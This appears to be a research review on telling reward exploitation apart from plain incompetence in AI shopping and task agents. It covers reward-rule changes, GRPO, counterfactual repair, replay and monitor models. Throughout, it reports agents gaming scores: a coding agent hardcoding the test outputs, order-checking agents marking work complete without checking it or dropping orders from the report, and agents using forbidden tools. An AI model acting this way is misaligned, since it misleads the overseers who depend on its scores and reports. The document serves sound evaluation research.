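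The favored position on the page depended on the model. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A test that only compares the first listing with the last could miss much of this variation. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the position effects persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a page image.

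Allouah and colleagues' main prompt named only a product category and asked for something that would suit a typical person. There was no right answer, so an agent that chose between similar products by their position did its user little harm. More worryingly, in separate tests where one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed the search by starting the agent with two product pages open in separate tabs and having it put one product in the basket. Their framework, ABxLab, alters web pages before the agent sees them. Across more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, they varied the order, ratings and prices, and added one-line nudges such as "This product is a best seller!"

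When ratings differed, most models bought the higher-rated product far more often, and the effect exceeded 80 percentage points for o4 Mini. When ratings were equal, price became the main influence, with an effect of 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The nudges raised Claude Sonnet 4's purchases of a product by 37 points in ordinary pairs and by 56 points when ratings and prices were both equal. Among thirty people who chose between the ordinary pairs, the nudges had an effect of 9.9 points, and the effects of order, rating and price were too small to distinguish from chance.

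The effect of order varied more than the others. GPT-4.1 Nano strongly preferred the product it viewed first, an effect of 89 points, and rating, price and nudges barely affected its choice. But when ratings were equal, 12 of the 17 models significantly preferred the product they viewed second, so language-model agents don't generally favor whatever comes first. Both pages were already open, so these order effects are faults in how the models compared the products, not the result of ending a search too early.

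Instructions worked better against nudges than against position. When the prompt mentioned that the user distrusts expert recommendations, the nudge effect almost disappeared.

### Accepting the first offer

A purchase can also depend on which offer arrives first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The buying agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with them, and can pay for one of the proposals they receive.

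The agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, in the contractor market, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. The size of the bias doesn't show how much it harms the customer. In a companion test on search results, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals in this test were also identical, accepting the first one did no harm, though the agents couldn't have known that without waiting for the others.

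The larger market, where the businesses differed, provides some evidence of harm. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers were worse off by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early, unsuitable proposals are part of the reason. But most of the models also contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so the first-offer habit isn't the only possible explanation.

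In the search-results test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three identical businesses, although both clearly favoured certain positions in Allouah and colleagues' product grid. A model's position bias in one interface evidently doesn't predict its bias in another, so an evaluator has to measure it in the shop where the bad purchase happened.

### Running the comparison on a WebShop agent

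None of these studies used WebShop, but its fixed catalogue and search engine make a matched control easy to build. In 40 episodes, the hypothetical agent A described earlier saw a suitable product but didn't open it. An evaluator could restart each of those episodes at the results page with the same ten products, putting the suitable one first in one version and eighth in the other. If A opened it in 34 of the 40 episodes when it was first and in 12 when it was eighth, A's failure to open it would depend heavily on position.

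That still doesn't show whether A judges products at all. To test this, the evaluator puts an unsuitable product first in another version. If A buys it about as often as it bought the suitable one, A is choosing by position. If A opens it, goes back and tries another, position only affects which product A looks at first.

The evaluator should calculate Δ from the success rate, because partial credit in the task score would hide much of the effect.

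Every position also needs to appear equally often, and the evaluator should check the results for each position before averaging them. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, warn that averages can hide position bias. If an agent always takes the first of two products, and a promotional sentence appears on the first product in exactly half the trials, the agent chooses the promoted product 50% of the time. That average makes the agent look indifferent to both position and promotion, even though it chooses by position alone.

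Choice rates also stop being useful for comparing promotions that nearly always work. Buecheler and colleagues instead raise the promoted product's price until the agent buys it only half the time, and report the extra price. Six of the promotions they tested won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increases that cancelled them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A shop evaluator could use the same method to compare the effect of a "best seller" label with that of a place at the top of the page.

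### Whether reward taught the agent to stop

The stopping habit explains the hasty purchases in *CAVEAT* without any reward exploitation. But the models may have learned this habit in training, from rewards that gave credit for any acceptable product or for finishing quickly. In that case, reward would still be the cause, though indirectly.

The scoring in *CAVEAT* is unlikely to have caused the wrong purchases. A program computes the score from the order record after checkout, and Li, Epperson and colleagues don't describe showing the agents any reward. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, however, the agents' prompt mentions the reward and adds that preferences the shopper never stated still count towards it, so those agents could try to choose products that increase their reward.

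Rewards from earlier training are harder to rule out. If GPT-5.6-Sol had simply learned to settle for near matches, it should also have settled for them in the matched control, a plain shop with plenty of them. It bought the best product there in 90% of episodes, which is some evidence against this simplest version of the objection. The control can't rule out that the model learned something subtler, such as stopping once a page shows several acceptable products.

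Researchers disagree about where such biases come from. Bansal and colleagues argue that the first-offer bias is too consistent across models to be just a product of training, and may reflect a deeper limitation in how language models handle a sequence of decisions. This isn't convincing, because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so a bias caused by training would also be consistent across models. Cherep and colleagues instead point to training data and reward signals, since the models don't share the mental limits that usually explain such biases in people, but neither group tested its explanation.

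Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. Because this position bias changed between versions of one model, a fixed limitation of language models is a poor explanation for it. But we can't tell from this result whether reward, new data or something else in the update caused the switch.

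An agent can learn the wrong habit even from an accurate reward, as happened in CoinRun, so a habit learned from reward isn't necessarily reward exploitation. An agent that learned to stop early from an accurate reward would stop on page 1 of the steered shop, and so would one that learned it from a reward that gave too much credit for near matches. Telling them apart would require training copies of the same model under different rewards and testing them in the same pair of shops.

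## Testing whether behaviour follows the reward

The most direct way to distinguish proxy-seeking from incompetence is to change the reward rule but keep the products, pages and instructions the same. A proxy-seeking agent should stop buying near matches once they no longer earn a reward, while an incapable one should keep making the same mistakes.

The agent has to find out about the change. An evaluator can train it further under the new rule or state the rule in the prompt.

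### Five changes to the payment rule

The simplest new rule gives a reward of 1 for a purchase that meets every requirement and 0 for everything else. Under this rule, buying the default variant in the earlier buy-now example scores 0 instead of 0.75, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early.

A gentler change gives options more weight. If each option counts w times as much as an attribute, the reward becomes

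reward = type coefficient × (attributes matched + w × options matched + price point) / (attributes asked + w × options asked + 1)

For an instruction with two attributes, one option and a price limit, buying the default variant earns a reward of 3 / (3 + w), where w is the weight on the option. The reward is 0.75 at WebShop's weight of 1, 0.50 at a weight of 3 and 0.25 at a weight of 9. Continuing was worth 0.70 in the example, so buying at once is better only while w is below about 1.3.

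The evaluator can also penalise wrong purchases, but a small penalty may not change the agent's behaviour. If a near match earns 0.75 and the penalty is 0.5, a wrong purchase still earns 0.25, more than the 0 for leaving without buying. With a penalty of 1, the same purchase earns −0.25, and the agent should buy only if its chance of a full match is above 20%. Below that, the best policy is to buy nothing, so the evaluator has to track the purchase rate as well as the quality of the purchases.

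WebShop has no "decline to buy" action, so an agent that finds nothing suitable can only buy something anyway or run out of steps. An evaluator could add an action that ends the episode for a fixed reward, such as 0.3. Under the ordinary reward formula, the agent would rarely gain by declining, because a near match earns more than 0.3. If only full matches earn a reward, and that reward is 1, the agent should decline whenever its chance of a full match is below 30%.

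With the decline button, the evaluator can also use tasks that have no right answer. The evaluator removes every suitable product from the catalogue, not just the target, and runs the scoring program over the remaining products to confirm that none can earn 1. Half of the tasks should stay intact, because otherwise an agent that always declines would look perfect, much as an agent that returned empty responses could pass τ-bench's impossible airline tasks.

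| Change | Agent that was chasing partial credit | Agent that can't do better | Result that is easy to misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only full matches pay | Compares more and selects options | Makes the same mistakes | No change, because full matches were too rare in training to learn from |
| Options count for more | Selects the right options more often | Clicks more options, but the wrong ones | More clicks without more matches |
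| Wrong purchases cost reward | Checks before it buys | Buys less often, and no better | Fewer wrong purchases only because there are fewer purchases |
| The agent may decline, and near matches earn nothing | Declines instead of buying a near match | Declines without regard to what is on offer | A low purchase rate that looks like caution |
| Suitable products removed from half the tasks | Buys near matches while they pay, and declines when they don't | Declines about equally often in both halves | Correct refusals by an agent that was merely lost |

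These designs follow from the reward formula. The closest published shopping experiment, described at the end of this section, penalised the use of unauthorised tools instead.

### Retraining a trained agent

For an agent that learned from the reward, the evaluator should make several copies of one checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training. Some copies should continue training under the old reward rule and the others under the new one, for the same number of steps on the same instructions. The copies that keep the old rule let the evaluator separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of more practice. The evaluator should then test both groups on held-out instructions and score every purchase under both rules.

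The effect of the new rule depends on how the agent learns. Several recent WebShop agents use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a method built on it. The agent attempts the same instruction several times, and training compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Suppose that in eight attempts the agent buys one full match and five near matches worth 0.75, and runs out of steps twice. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the standard one:

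| Attempts | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage if only full matches pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 full match | +1.15 | +2.65 |
| 5 near matches | +0.44 each | −0.38 each |
| 2 without a purchase | −1.69 each | −0.38 each |

With partial credit, the five near matches together receive a positive advantage of 2.2, almost twice that of the single full match. Training can therefore make near matches more common even though a full match earns a higher reward. Under the new rule, training discourages near matches.

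Full-match-only reward works as a test only if the agent sometimes finds a full match. If it does so in 5% of attempts, about 66% of groups of eight contain no full match. Every attempt in those groups earns 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the agent learns nothing about the task from them. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post on reward hacking in a word-guessing game, describes this problem in a model of 0.5 billion parameters, which solved so few games that it first had to be trained on examples from a hand-written player. For a weak shopping agent, heavier option weights are a better test, because partial improvements still raise the reward.

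How quickly the behaviour changes is also informative. An agent that already knows how to select a size should start doing so soon after the rule changes, whereas one that has to learn the skill will probably improve slowly. This is only a rough guide, since the speed also depends on the learning rate and on how often the agent tries the better behaviour.

### Telling a prompted agent the rule

An evaluator can't retrain most commercial models, but can tell them in the prompt how the shop scores purchases. The added text may change behaviour just by making the prompt longer, so a control prompt needs neutral text of the same length, such as a description of the shop's history.

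A scoring rule that mentions options also reminds the agent that options exist, so neutral text isn't enough of a control. A better comparison uses two scoring rules in nearly identical words, one that gives partial credit and one that gives credit only for a full match. The table shows invented option rates for the hypothetical agent A, which selected the right options in 33% of the episodes where it had a suitable product open.

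| Text added to the prompt | Option rate if payment matters | Option rate if A only needed a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 33% | 33% |
| Near matches earn partial credit | 35% | 60% |
| Only full matches earn anything | 62% | 61% |

Even the middle column doesn't prove that A wants reward. An agent trying to please the user would respond in the same way, because a rule that gives no reward for the wrong size also implies that the user won't accept it.

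An evaluator can test whether an agent follows the reward or the user's request by making the two conflict. The prompt could state that the score counts only attributes and price, while the user still asks for a size 9. If an agent that normally selects sizes stops doing so, it is following the reward instead of the request. If it keeps selecting them, the stated reward has little effect on its behaviour. This test needs an agent that usually gets the options right, because one that rarely selects them would show little change even if it were following the reward.

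### Reading the log of a training run

If the agent was trained on the shop's reward, the evaluator may be able to see the behaviour develop. At each checkpoint, the reward log should record the task score and its components, the success rate, the episode length and the share of episodes that end without a purchase. Plotting these together shows where a rise in reward came from.

Researchers also need a measure that the agent isn't training on. For example, people could score 100 purchases from every tenth checkpoint. Without such a measure, an agent that learns which wordings the scoring program accepts will look like an agent that is learning to shop.

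| Pattern over training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Score, options and success rise while episodes get shorter | The agent is learning to shop efficiently |
| Score rises, options fall and success stays flat | The agent is moving towards near matches, either because they pay or because it is stuck |
| Score and success rise, but people don't rate the purchases any better | The agent is learning the quirks of the scoring program |
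| Episodes get shorter and the other curves stay flat | The agent is dropping wasted steps |

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* gives a formal version of this comparison. It counts a trained model as a hacker only if the model's proxy score rises and its true score falls, compared with the model it started from, on the same 200 secret words. The true score gives more credit for solving a word in fewer turns. The strongest hacker in the post solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0%, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took more turns. Judged only by the share of games solved, the model would have appeared to improve.

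The post also reports that in some runs, reward farming appeared during training but had disappeared by the final checkpoint, so an evaluator who saves only the last model may miss it. One model met the test's criteria for hacking but did not meet them in a repeat evaluation. When an evaluator screens many checkpoints, a few will meet those criteria by chance, so each candidate needs a second test on fresh instructions.

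Judging a new agent from an old agent's logs would save the effort of running the new one. The usual method weights each recorded episode by how likely the new agent would be to act the same way. This failed in the Wordle experiment because the hackers behaved so differently that almost none of the old data applied to them. The old data also covered the best honest improvement poorly, and none of six diagnostics was specific to hacking, so the old logs could be used to detect that a model had changed but not whether it had started to cheat.

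### WebShop's agent before and after reinforcement learning

Yao and colleagues published enough figures for others to apply this reading to their agent. They trained it to imitate people, then continued training it with reinforcement learning on WebShop's reward. They also tested the agent with and without the reinforcement learning on the real Amazon and eBay sites, using 100 instructions and scoring the results by hand.

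| | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| Success rate | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| Option score | 45.2 | 38.9 |
| Average episode length | 9.4 | 4.5 or 4.8 |
| Amazon: score / success | 61.5 / 27% | 65.9 / 25% |
| Amazon: attributes / options | 60.7 / 53.7 | 71.6 / 47.0 |
| eBay: score / success | 58.2 / 21% | 62.3 / 21% |
| eBay: attributes / options | 60.2 / 52.3 | 69.1 / 39.5 |

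The paper reports a final episode length of 4.8 in its discussion and 4.5 in its results table. Both figures lead to the same conclusion.

The fall in success is too small to distinguish from chance. On 500 test instructions, 0.4 percentage points is two purchases, and a comparison of two independent samples of that size would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points. The rise in the score isn't large either. The imitation agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.9 across random seeds. When Yao and colleagues made that agent always use its top search query, instead of one picked at random from its top five, it scored 62.0 and succeeded 30.8% of the time without reinforcement learning.

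The fall in options and the shorter episodes are more convincing. The fall in options also appears on both real shops, where people did the scoring, so WebShop's search engine and matching rules can't fully explain it.

The case for reward exploitation starts with the score gain after reinforcement learning, all of which came from purchases that were still wrong in some respect. Partial credit rose from 30.8 to 33.7 points of the score, while full matches fell from 29.1 to 28.7. The agent matched attributes, product type and price better but got more of the options wrong.

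But neglecting options doesn't increase the reward under this formula. Suppose the agent has a product open that would earn 0.75, and clicking the right button for one more option would add 0.25. A wrong click would only delay the reward slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99, clicking is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above about 3%. An agent exploiting the reward skilfully would therefore guess at options rather than ignore them.

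The agent may instead have been buying products that didn't offer the requested option. After reinforcement learning, it made fewer searches and looked at fewer products, and according to the results table no episode was longer than five steps. That left little room to go back and compare products. But episodes averaged 4.5 steps, so at most a quarter of them could have consisted only of searching, opening a product and buying it. The two hasty purchases that Yao and colleagues printed were therefore not typical, and in most episodes the agent probably clicked an option or two before buying.

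Some of the lost steps may have been useless. The imitation agent chose each click at random, weighted by its estimate of how likely a person was to make it, because always taking the most likely click could leave it moving back and forth between two pages. Some of its 9.4 steps were therefore probably wandering. Discounting would also have favoured shorter episodes. If the discount factor was 0.99, saving 4.6 steps on a purchase worth 0.6 would add almost 0.03 to its discounted value, about as much as the total improvement in the task score.

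Yao and colleagues conclude that the agent became greedier and less exploratory, and they suggest rewarding exploration during training. Their explanation fits the figures better than deliberate exploitation does. The agent seems to have settled on a routine it could learn quickly, and partial credit gave that routine enough reward for the agent to keep using it. Anyone with the original logs could check how often the purchased product offered the requested option. If it usually did, the agent was failing to select options; otherwise, it was buying too soon. Measuring how much partial credit contributed would require repeating the reinforcement learning from the same imitation checkpoint with a reward given only for full matches.

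### How early success can trap an agent

Exploitation and weak exploration can also occur together, as Çağatan and Zhao found when they trained small language models on their grid puzzles. The puzzles have an observed reward, which the model trains on, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did badly on both before training. The gap between the two rewards appeared only after training, so training produced it in these models.

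In the boat race, the models learned the same back-and-forth routine that GPT-5-mini had used without training. The larger models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. A much larger Qwen model, which had not been trained on the puzzle, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24.07 and a hidden reward of 48.42. Going back and forth earned almost as much observed reward as completing laps, so the observed reward provided little incentive to change.

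Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to early competence. The models could interpret the grid well enough to find the nearest reward at once. The back-and-forth routine did better than the other attempts in its group, so GRPO reinforced it, and the models never tried a full lap. A shopping agent could get stuck in the same way if buying a near match works from the start and a full match requires several correct choices in a row. Training can't reinforce full matches if the agent never makes them, even though they earn a higher reward.

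Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, showing the models more of their own history, and rewarding them for acting more randomly, but none of these removed the trap. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed it. Larger models helped somewhat in Absent Supervisor, a puzzle where taking a forbidden shortcut goes unpunished if nobody is watching. There the 14-billion-parameter model reached a hidden reward of about 25 against an observed reward of about 40, in runs that stopped before training had settled.

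Another of their puzzles shows how an agent can learn to finish quickly under a reward with no such gap. In Island Navigation, the model has to reach a goal without stepping into the water, and it loses 1 point for every step. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. Training reinforced the mistake because ending quickly in the water lost fewer points than wandering for a long time. The agent had misread the map, but in a log it would look as if it had learned to save effort.

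An agent can also score well because it misunderstands the task, as the Qwen model did when it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect. In a shop with a decline button, an agent might decline because it couldn't find the Buy button. A test with only impossible tasks would count this as good judgement, and the intact tasks guard against that error.

### Flaws that agents don't exploit

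*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports a counterexample to Çağatan and Zhao's view that reward hacking is a natural result of training capable models on an imperfect reward. All seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning on flawed rewards failed, and several produced better players instead. One reward gave more credit for a right letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place, yet the model trained on it solved 68.0% of its games, up from 57.5%.

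The author's explanation is that cheating earned too little extra reward. In the early attempts, the best realistic exploit earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more than good play. A later version raised the advantage to about 1.2, because every extra turn earned more reward. Some reward farming appeared during training but didn't last. The author finally produced reward-hacking agents by training the model to imitate a scripted cheat.

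These results come from one random seed and one very small model, so they can't show how large an advantage must be before an agent learns to exploit it. They do show that an evaluator shouldn't infer exploitation just because the reward has a flaw. In the earlier buy-now example, stopping early was worth only 0.05 more than carrying on, and an agent might never discover such a small advantage during training.

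### Scores of agents trained in 2026

WebShop scores have risen considerably since 2022. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 1.5 billion parameters with ReBel. The model writes down its beliefs about its situation before each action, and training rewards beliefs that later pages confirm. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxMO, which adjusts the credit for each attempt according to how hard the task is and compares steps taken in similar situations. Both papers also tested GRPO and GiGPO, a version of GRPO that gives credit to individual steps.

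| Method and model size | Source | Task score | Success rate | Average reward of failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5B | Tang and colleagues | 75.8 | 56.8% | 0.44 |
| GRPO, 1.5B | Fang and colleagues | 73.1 | 52.2% | 0.44 |
| GiGPO, 1.5B | Tang and colleagues | 83.5 | 67.4% | 0.49 |
| GiGPO, 1.5B | Fang and colleagues | 81.7 | 62.3% | 0.51 |
| ReBel, 1.5B | Tang and colleagues | 79.8 | 75.1% | 0.19 |
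| ProxMO, 1.5B | Fang and colleagues | 85.3 | 67.1% | 0.55 |
| ProxMO, 7B | Fang and colleagues | 87.2 | 76.5% | 0.46 |

The last column, which follows from the other two, shows why the choice of measure still matters. GiGPO beats ReBel by 3.7 points on the task score but loses by 7.7 points on success. ReBel's agent gets little partial credit when it fails, so it must be ending many failed episodes without a purchase or buying poor matches. ReBel also had a head start because Tang and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples. Small leads deserve little weight, since the results for GiGPO at the same model size differ by about five points of success between the two papers.

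A high average score on failed episodes does not by itself show that an agent has learned to seek partial credit, because an agent that tries for a full match and gets one detail wrong will also earn it. ProxMO may be an example. Fang and colleagues describe the method for episodes that earn either 0 or 1. If they trained on WebShop this way, the agent earned nothing for near matches during training, yet it still averaged 0.46 on its failed episodes.

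Several of these agents have a higher success rate than the expert shoppers in the original study, who reached 59.6%, but that doesn't make them better shoppers. The agents trained on the benchmark's reward and could learn which wordings it accepts, while the experts lost points for acceptable purchases. When scored by hand, the experts averaged 89.9, which is higher than every task score in the table.

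For WebShop, the main results in both papers include the score and success rate but not the episode length, so they don't show whether today's agents still stop as early as the 2022 agent did. Shorter episodes are a warning sign only when success doesn't rise with them. In ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, Tang and colleagues report that ReBel's average episode fell from about 29.9 steps to 9.2 during training, and that it finished with a success rate of 93.2%.

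### A shop that ignores how the agent found the product

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the published experiment closest to changing WebShop's reward rule. The researchers added two tools to the shop, one that recommends the best product among the visible results and one that searches the internal product database. The documentation states that both tools are for human analysts, not for ordinary shopping assistance. WebShop's usual reward depends only on the purchase, so an agent that uses the tools loses no reward.

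The researchers then changed the agent's reward. A second model, the monitor, read the whole episode and reported any misconduct it found. A third model checked the report against the record, and the agent lost reward if this model confirmed it. The researchers kept training the monitor too, so that it could keep up with the agent. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent made a fully correct purchase without using either tool, and the average number of calls to these tools per episode.

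| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Tool use penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0%, 5.17 calls | 0%, 1.02 calls | 67.2%, no calls |
| Qwen3-4B | 0%, 1.52 calls | 1.6%, 1.05 calls | 79.7%, no calls |
| Qwen3-8B | 0%, 1.38 calls | 0%, 1.16 calls | 85.9%, no calls |

The percentages and their margins of error are consistent with tests of 64 episodes for the two smaller models and 128 for the largest. Even with so few episodes, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the agents' behaviour did follow the reward.

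The reward didn't create the habit, though, because all three models were already using the tools before any training on the shop. They may have ignored the documentation or failed to understand it. Ordinary training reduced the calls to about one per episode, but it gave the agents no reason to stop.

Whether the agents could already shop properly is less clear. Training with the penalty also gave them practice at shopping without the tools, so some of the 67% to 86% may be a new skill. The same experiment shows that an agent can obey the rule without shopping well. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained Gemma to monitor its own reasoning instead, it stopped using the tools completely but still made no fully correct purchases.

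A further control would help to distinguish skill the agent already had from skill it gained during retraining. The evaluator could take the same checkpoint, remove the tools from the shop, and train it for the same number of steps on the ordinary reward. If this agent starts buying well almost at once, it could already shop well and had been using the tools because that was easier. If it improves only slowly, it had been relying on the tools because it couldn't shop well without them.

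## Judging single episodes by replay, repair and monitors

Changing the reward shows how an agent tends to behave, but it takes many episodes. Sometimes an evaluator has to explain a single purchase, perhaps because a customer complained about it. The usual warning sign of reward exploitation is a score higher than the agent's real progress, but honest mistakes that the scoring program can't detect produce the same gap.

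### Same score, different behaviour

In Kezendirane's order-checking task, an agent compares orders with delivery records, enters the quantity delivered for each order, and submits a report. The score shown to the agent is the share of orders in the report that it has marked complete. Its tools let it raise this score without doing the work, by removing orders from the report or marking them complete without checking them. A hidden program measures real progress as the share of required orders with a correct entry.

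Kezendirane scripted three episodes with the same six orders:

| What the agent did | Visible score | Real progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, got three of them wrong, and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Checked three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checked three orders and removed the other three from the report | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

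Only the last column separates the honest failure from the two exploits. It comes from counterfactual repair, which undoes a suspect action in the recorded final state and recomputes the score. If the score falls, the action had inflated it.

Research on coding agents shows how easily people can misread a gap between test scores. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combine those features. It called the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps.

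Weak programming skill is a better explanation than cheating for much of the difference between weaker and stronger models. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written parts that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say this failure wasn't deliberate, though their measure counts it as reward hacking.

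They also found one unmistakable exploit. An agent asked to build a compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that chose between versions kept the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

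In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) checked by hand the 14 solutions from three coding agents that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, three were shortcuts that the researchers considered misaligned but not clear hacks, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also failed to catch three other shortcuts by Claude Code.

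### How the labelling works

Kezendirane's program labels an episode in five steps:

1. It replays the recorded actions in a fresh simulator and checks that every result and the final state match the record.
2. It looks for two suspect actions: removing a required order that the agent hadn't resolved, and marking an order complete when no entry cites that order's own delivery records. It judges each action by the state just before it.
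3. It repairs the final state, either by putting the removed orders back or by clearing the unsupported completion marks, and recomputes the score.
4. It compares the two scores. If the original is higher, the exploit succeeded. If not, the agent made an unsuccessful attempt.
5. If it found no suspect action, it labels the episode an honest success or an ordinary failure, depending on whether the agent submitted a correct entry for every required order.

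In the third scripted episode, the agent completed all three orders left in its report and scored 3/3. Restoring the missing orders lowers the score to 3/6. The honest agent had cited real evidence for most of its entries. Its score stays at 1.0 because the repair clears unsupported marks only if the second step has found any.

These labels can't show intent, as noted earlier, and the program recognises only exploits that someone has already described.

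### Repairing a shopping episode

Nobody appears to have published a counterfactual repair of shopping episodes, so the version below is an untested adaptation.

The order-checking method can't be applied here unchanged. In the earlier buy-now example, selecting the requested option in the final state raises the reward from 0.75 to 1.0, so a test that detects only inflated scores would never flag the skipped option.

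The repair is still useful for finding the mistake:

| Reward after selecting the requested options | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| It rises to 1.0 | The agent chose a suitable product and failed only on the options |
| It rises but stays below 1.0 | The options were wrong, and so was something else |
| It can't rise, because the product doesn't offer those options | The agent chose the wrong product |

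To look for unearned credit, the evaluator could instead remove credit for every requirement that the agent had no evidence for when it clicked Buy. Suppose one of the two attributes in the example appears only in the description, which the agent never opened. Without credit for that attribute, the reward falls from 0.75 to (1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.50, so the agent got 0.25 for something it hadn't checked. This resembles clearing an unsupported completion mark, but the agent may have been lucky, or the search engine may have matched the attribute.

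When a shop's scoring rewards speed, an early purchase can inflate the score in Kezendirane's sense. Under the time penalty described earlier, replacing the hasty near match with the careful purchase would lower the score from 0.675 to 0.6.

However, repairing the final state would miss the use of the forbidden shopping tools described earlier. Deleting a tool call from the record does not change the purchase or its reward, so the evaluator would have to rerun the episode without the tool.

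### Letting the agent continue

A skipped check needs a rerun too, because opening a description doesn't change what is on the order. The evaluator can restore the page as it was just before the purchase, open the description, and let the same agent carry on.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this method in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issue refunds and correct stock records. Canale and Soulis restore the state before one step, replace one action, and let the agent continue five times. They then subtract a placebo's success rate from the success rate of these runs. The placebo replays the agent's original action, as Liao and Liang's baseline does.

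Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to choose the replacement action in 62 failed episodes. The best model's choices raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo did. But no difference between any two models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were five episodes that no model could repair.

This placebo doesn't work for a purchase, because replaying the click on Buy always gives the old reward. The unaided reruns from the restored page, described earlier, are a better baseline. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly has the same agent redo one step and measures how much the outcomes shift, though its validation uses only synthetic examples.

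Replacing an action can make an episode succeed without correcting the original mistake. A new search just before the purchase might find the right product even if the agent first went wrong with its first query. Blaming the last action by default is also unreliable. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. In WebShop, every wrong purchase ends with a click on Buy, so a judge that always blamed that click would seem plausible but explain little.

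Reading the transcript can't replace these reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. In one safety benchmark they examined, 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the first figure is little evidence of a particular weakness. Similarly, if most of a shopping agent's failures involve product options, that may be because most instructions ask for them.

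A rerun is informative only if the restored shop behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulator whose tools failed at random and restored each one several times. Restored copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the simulator's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference.

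WebShop's fixed catalogue and search engine make replay easier, but an evaluator who adds random stock shortages or advertisements should save the random sequence too. The evaluator should also compare the restored shop with the original episode, because two restored copies can share the same error.

### Monitors that read the log

When nobody can rerun the shop, an evaluator can have a monitor model read the trajectory and rate how suspicious it is. Kezendirane tested several monitors on 60 episodes by Llama 3.1 8B, a small agent that was not instructed to cheat. Replay and repair identified 14 exploit attempts, 12 of them successful, and 35 honest failures.

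| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught, out of 14 | Honest failures wrongly flagged, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt that lists the two forbidden actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt that defines manipulation by its effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with the effect-based prompt | 9 | 1 |
| A simple program with two rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the 8B monitor's prompt reduced one kind of error but increased another. Gemini separated exploits from honest failures better, flagging at most three honest failures under any prompt. It was also much better at the order-checking task itself, completing 9 of 10 episodes of a simpler test, while the 8B model completed 2 of 10. A monitor may need to be good at the task it judges, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

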